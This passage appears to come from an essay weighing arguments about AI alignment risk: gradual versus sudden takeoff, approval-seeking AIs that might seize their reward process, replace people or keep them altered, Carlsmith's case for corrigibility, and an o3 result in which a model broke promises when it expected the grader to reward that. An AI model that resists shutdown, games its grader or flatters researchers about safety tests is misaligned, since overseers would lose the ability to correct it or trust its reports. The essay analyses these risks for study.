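Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would remove this kind of protection. Most goals are easier to achieve if nobody shuts you down or changes your mind, so a capable AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist correction. In their view, engineers can test their ideas only before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, but the ideas have to work on the first attempt once it is.

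Barnett and colleagues deny that there will be such a sharp division. Their example of something in between is Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which can't take over the world. They think AIs will probably pass through a similar stage, which would give people time to find and fix problems. They argue that this has already worked, because OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

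A gradual transition would help most with faults that people can see. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to captive dragons, which would turn on their owners once fully grown, whether they had grown quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues reply that we know nothing about dragons. They also compare suspicion of well-behaved AIs to suspecting that a colleague's homemade cookies are part of a plot to poison the office. Such a plot is possible, but we shouldn't believe in it without specific evidence.

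That was a fair reply in November 2025. The o3 results of July 2026 provide a little specific evidence, though not of a plot. They show that a model's honesty can depend on what it predicts the grader will reward, so developers who see only honest behaviour may be wrong to think they have fixed the problem.

How well companies use the time they have also matters. *abramdemski's Shortform* describes two possible directions. In one, recent measures against chatbot-induced psychosis show that AI companies can act effectively, and those measures keep improving. In the other, companies keep training too simplistically on thumbs-up feedback and act only to avoid a public backlash. So far, companies have done some of each. The second direction is worse than it looks if AI becomes more persuasive, because a system very good at winning approval would also be good at preventing the backlash that currently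 prompts repairs.

The history of repairs therefore makes the future look safer than it is, unless people keep control at every stage. If they do, today's mistakes are the kind of early failures Barnett and colleagues describe, which do limited damage.

### Would an AI that wanted approval keep people alive?

Nobody has tested what an AI would do with unlimited power if it did acquire a lasting desire for approval, so the arguments on both sides are speculative.

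An AI optimized for approval has a reason to keep its users alive and interested only if living people are the easiest source of whatever it counts as approval. That reason makes it seem safer than an AI optimized for paperclips, and it is the main reason to see distorted care, rather than extinction, as the natural successor to today's products. If the AI can get approval more easily from another source, the reason no longer holds.

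| What the AI counts as approval | Cheapest source | What happens to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A high number in a computer | Control of the computer | It doesn't need them |
| A favourable judgement by any mind | Huge numbers of simple minds that like everything | It replaces them |
| A favourable judgement by the people now alive | The same people, altered to like everything | It keeps them in a form they would reject |
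| The judgement those people would make if well informed and unaltered | Treating them well | It keeps them and helps them |

Højmark and colleagues write that a reward-seeker might eventually try to seize the reward process, which is the possibility in the first row. For the second row, suppose the AI has enough resources to support 10 billion people, and a mind that does nothing but approve needs a thousandth of what a person needs. The AI could replace the people with 10 trillion of these minds. If it cared about average approval instead of the total, it would have no reason to create more minds, but it could raise the average by getting rid of anyone who was hard to please.

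Yudkowsky and Soares expect this sort of substitution whatever the AI wants. *Book Review*, which condenses their book, gives the conclusion as "We won't make the best pets." If people satisfy one of the AI's desires, it can design something that satisfies that desire better.

An AI that cared about people might keep them rather than replace them with easier sources of approval, because caring about someone doesn't usually mean looking for whoever approves most readily. Parents don't exchange a sulky child for a more grateful one, and Christiano made a similar point about people's concern for actual cows. Carlsmith finds it an interesting question whether this kind of concern is common enough among intelligent minds to provide some comfort, though he is sympathetic to the worry that only a narrow range of possible minds would have it. An AI also might not maximize anything. If its liking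 for approval were one habit among many, it might never look for the easiest source.

Distorted care, the third row, requires an AI with an odd combination of traits: attachment to particular people and indifference to whether their approval is genuine. Training on users' ratings could conceivably produce that combination, since the ratings come from real people. But in most reinforcement learning a reward model scores the outputs, so developers have already replaced human raters with a cheaper source of approval. Current products depend on living users for revenue and much of their feedback, which probably makes these products look like better evidence for human survival than they are.

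### Do an AI's motives have to be exactly right?

These arguments about power and easily won approval assume an AI that decides for itself what to do with the future. Yudkowsky calls an AI a "sovereign" if people could safely let it optimize everything without further correction. Carlsmith agrees that current methods can't produce motives good enough for that, so he prefers AIs that follow instructions without going rogue (resisting shutdown, evading control or seizing power). He argues that such AIs can be safe even with fairly strange or flawed motives.

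His argument depends on the difference between judging actions and optimizing outcomes. Someone who refuses to lie will refuse now even if this leads her to tell five lies later. She rejects any action that is a lie, rather than trying to minimize how many lies she or anyone else tells. An AI could treat resisting shutdown in the same way, rejecting any plan that involved it and then choosing among the rest.

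A filter of this kind tolerates errors better than a target does. Image classifiers recognise most new photographs of cats, although engineers can fool them with pictures that wouldn't fool a person. Searching for the image that a classifier rates as most cat-like is a harder test, because the search favours images that the classifier wrongly rates highly. Carlsmith also imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", a concept that differs slightly from honesty in unusual cases. Such an AI could still be trustworthy where it matters, just as two honest people can both be trustworthy while disagreeing about white lies.

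If he is right, today's cases overstate the danger. A tendency to flatter is a nuisance in an assistant that lets its developers retrain it, but in a sovereign AI it could determine how everyone lives.

Carlsmith attaches serious caveats to this. People will want some AIs to pursue long-term goals, such as making money over several years, and such an AI has a reason to look for ways around its restrictions. For example, an AI that won't lie might find a way to take power without lying. Developers also have to give each restriction the right weight, because the goal will override a restriction that is too weak, while one that is too strong could make the AI too cautious to be useful. Finally, the safest tests are in situations where the AI can't do serious harm, so developers have to rely on its good behaviour carrying over to situations where it can.

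In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith said that nobody has yet made a case for the "fragility of corrigibility" comparable to the case for the fragility of value. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* describes corrigibility as "a tendency for AIs to let humans change their values". But when audience members raised very rapid progress, a switch to a new kind of AI, and AIs that search widely for unusual plans, Carlsmith conceded that each could make the problem harder. He remains alarmed by the prospect of relying on superintelligent systems whose motives nobody understands.

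Yudkowsky and Soares proposed corrigibility as a research goal in 2014 and now doubt that current methods can achieve it. In their essay on corrigibility, they predict that training an AI to be corrigible will produce a brittle proxy, behaviour that looks cooperative in training but goes wrong in a smarter system. Training on thumbs-up ratings has the same problem, except that it produces apparent helpfulness rather than apparent obedience.

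They also think corrigibility conflicts with intelligence. Solving a hard problem means finding a way around obstacles, and a programmer's restriction is an obstacle like any other. They therefore expect that trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible would probably ruin one quality or both. Max Harms, their colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the only safe design would have no values of its own and would defer entirely to its operators. He says no AI company is working on such a design.

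Carlsmith replies that these arguments show only that AIs will be imperfect, not that they will fail catastrophically in the situations that matter. This reasonably answers the claim that strange motives guarantee disaster, but the o3 experiment shows how a restriction can fail in practice. The late version usually broke its promise when it believed that the grader would reward doing so. The result is a warning about what capability training does by itself, but it provides little evidence about whether safety training could have prevented the broken promises.

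Flattery is also a particular problem for Carlsmith's approach. He hopes that AIs somewhat better than today's will help researchers make the next generation safe, but people would have to judge whether that help was good. If a researcher asked a sycophantic assistant whether her safety test was sound, it might tell her the test was excellent. The assistant could obey every instruction and accept shutdown, yet nobody would shut it down because it had assured everyone that things were going well.
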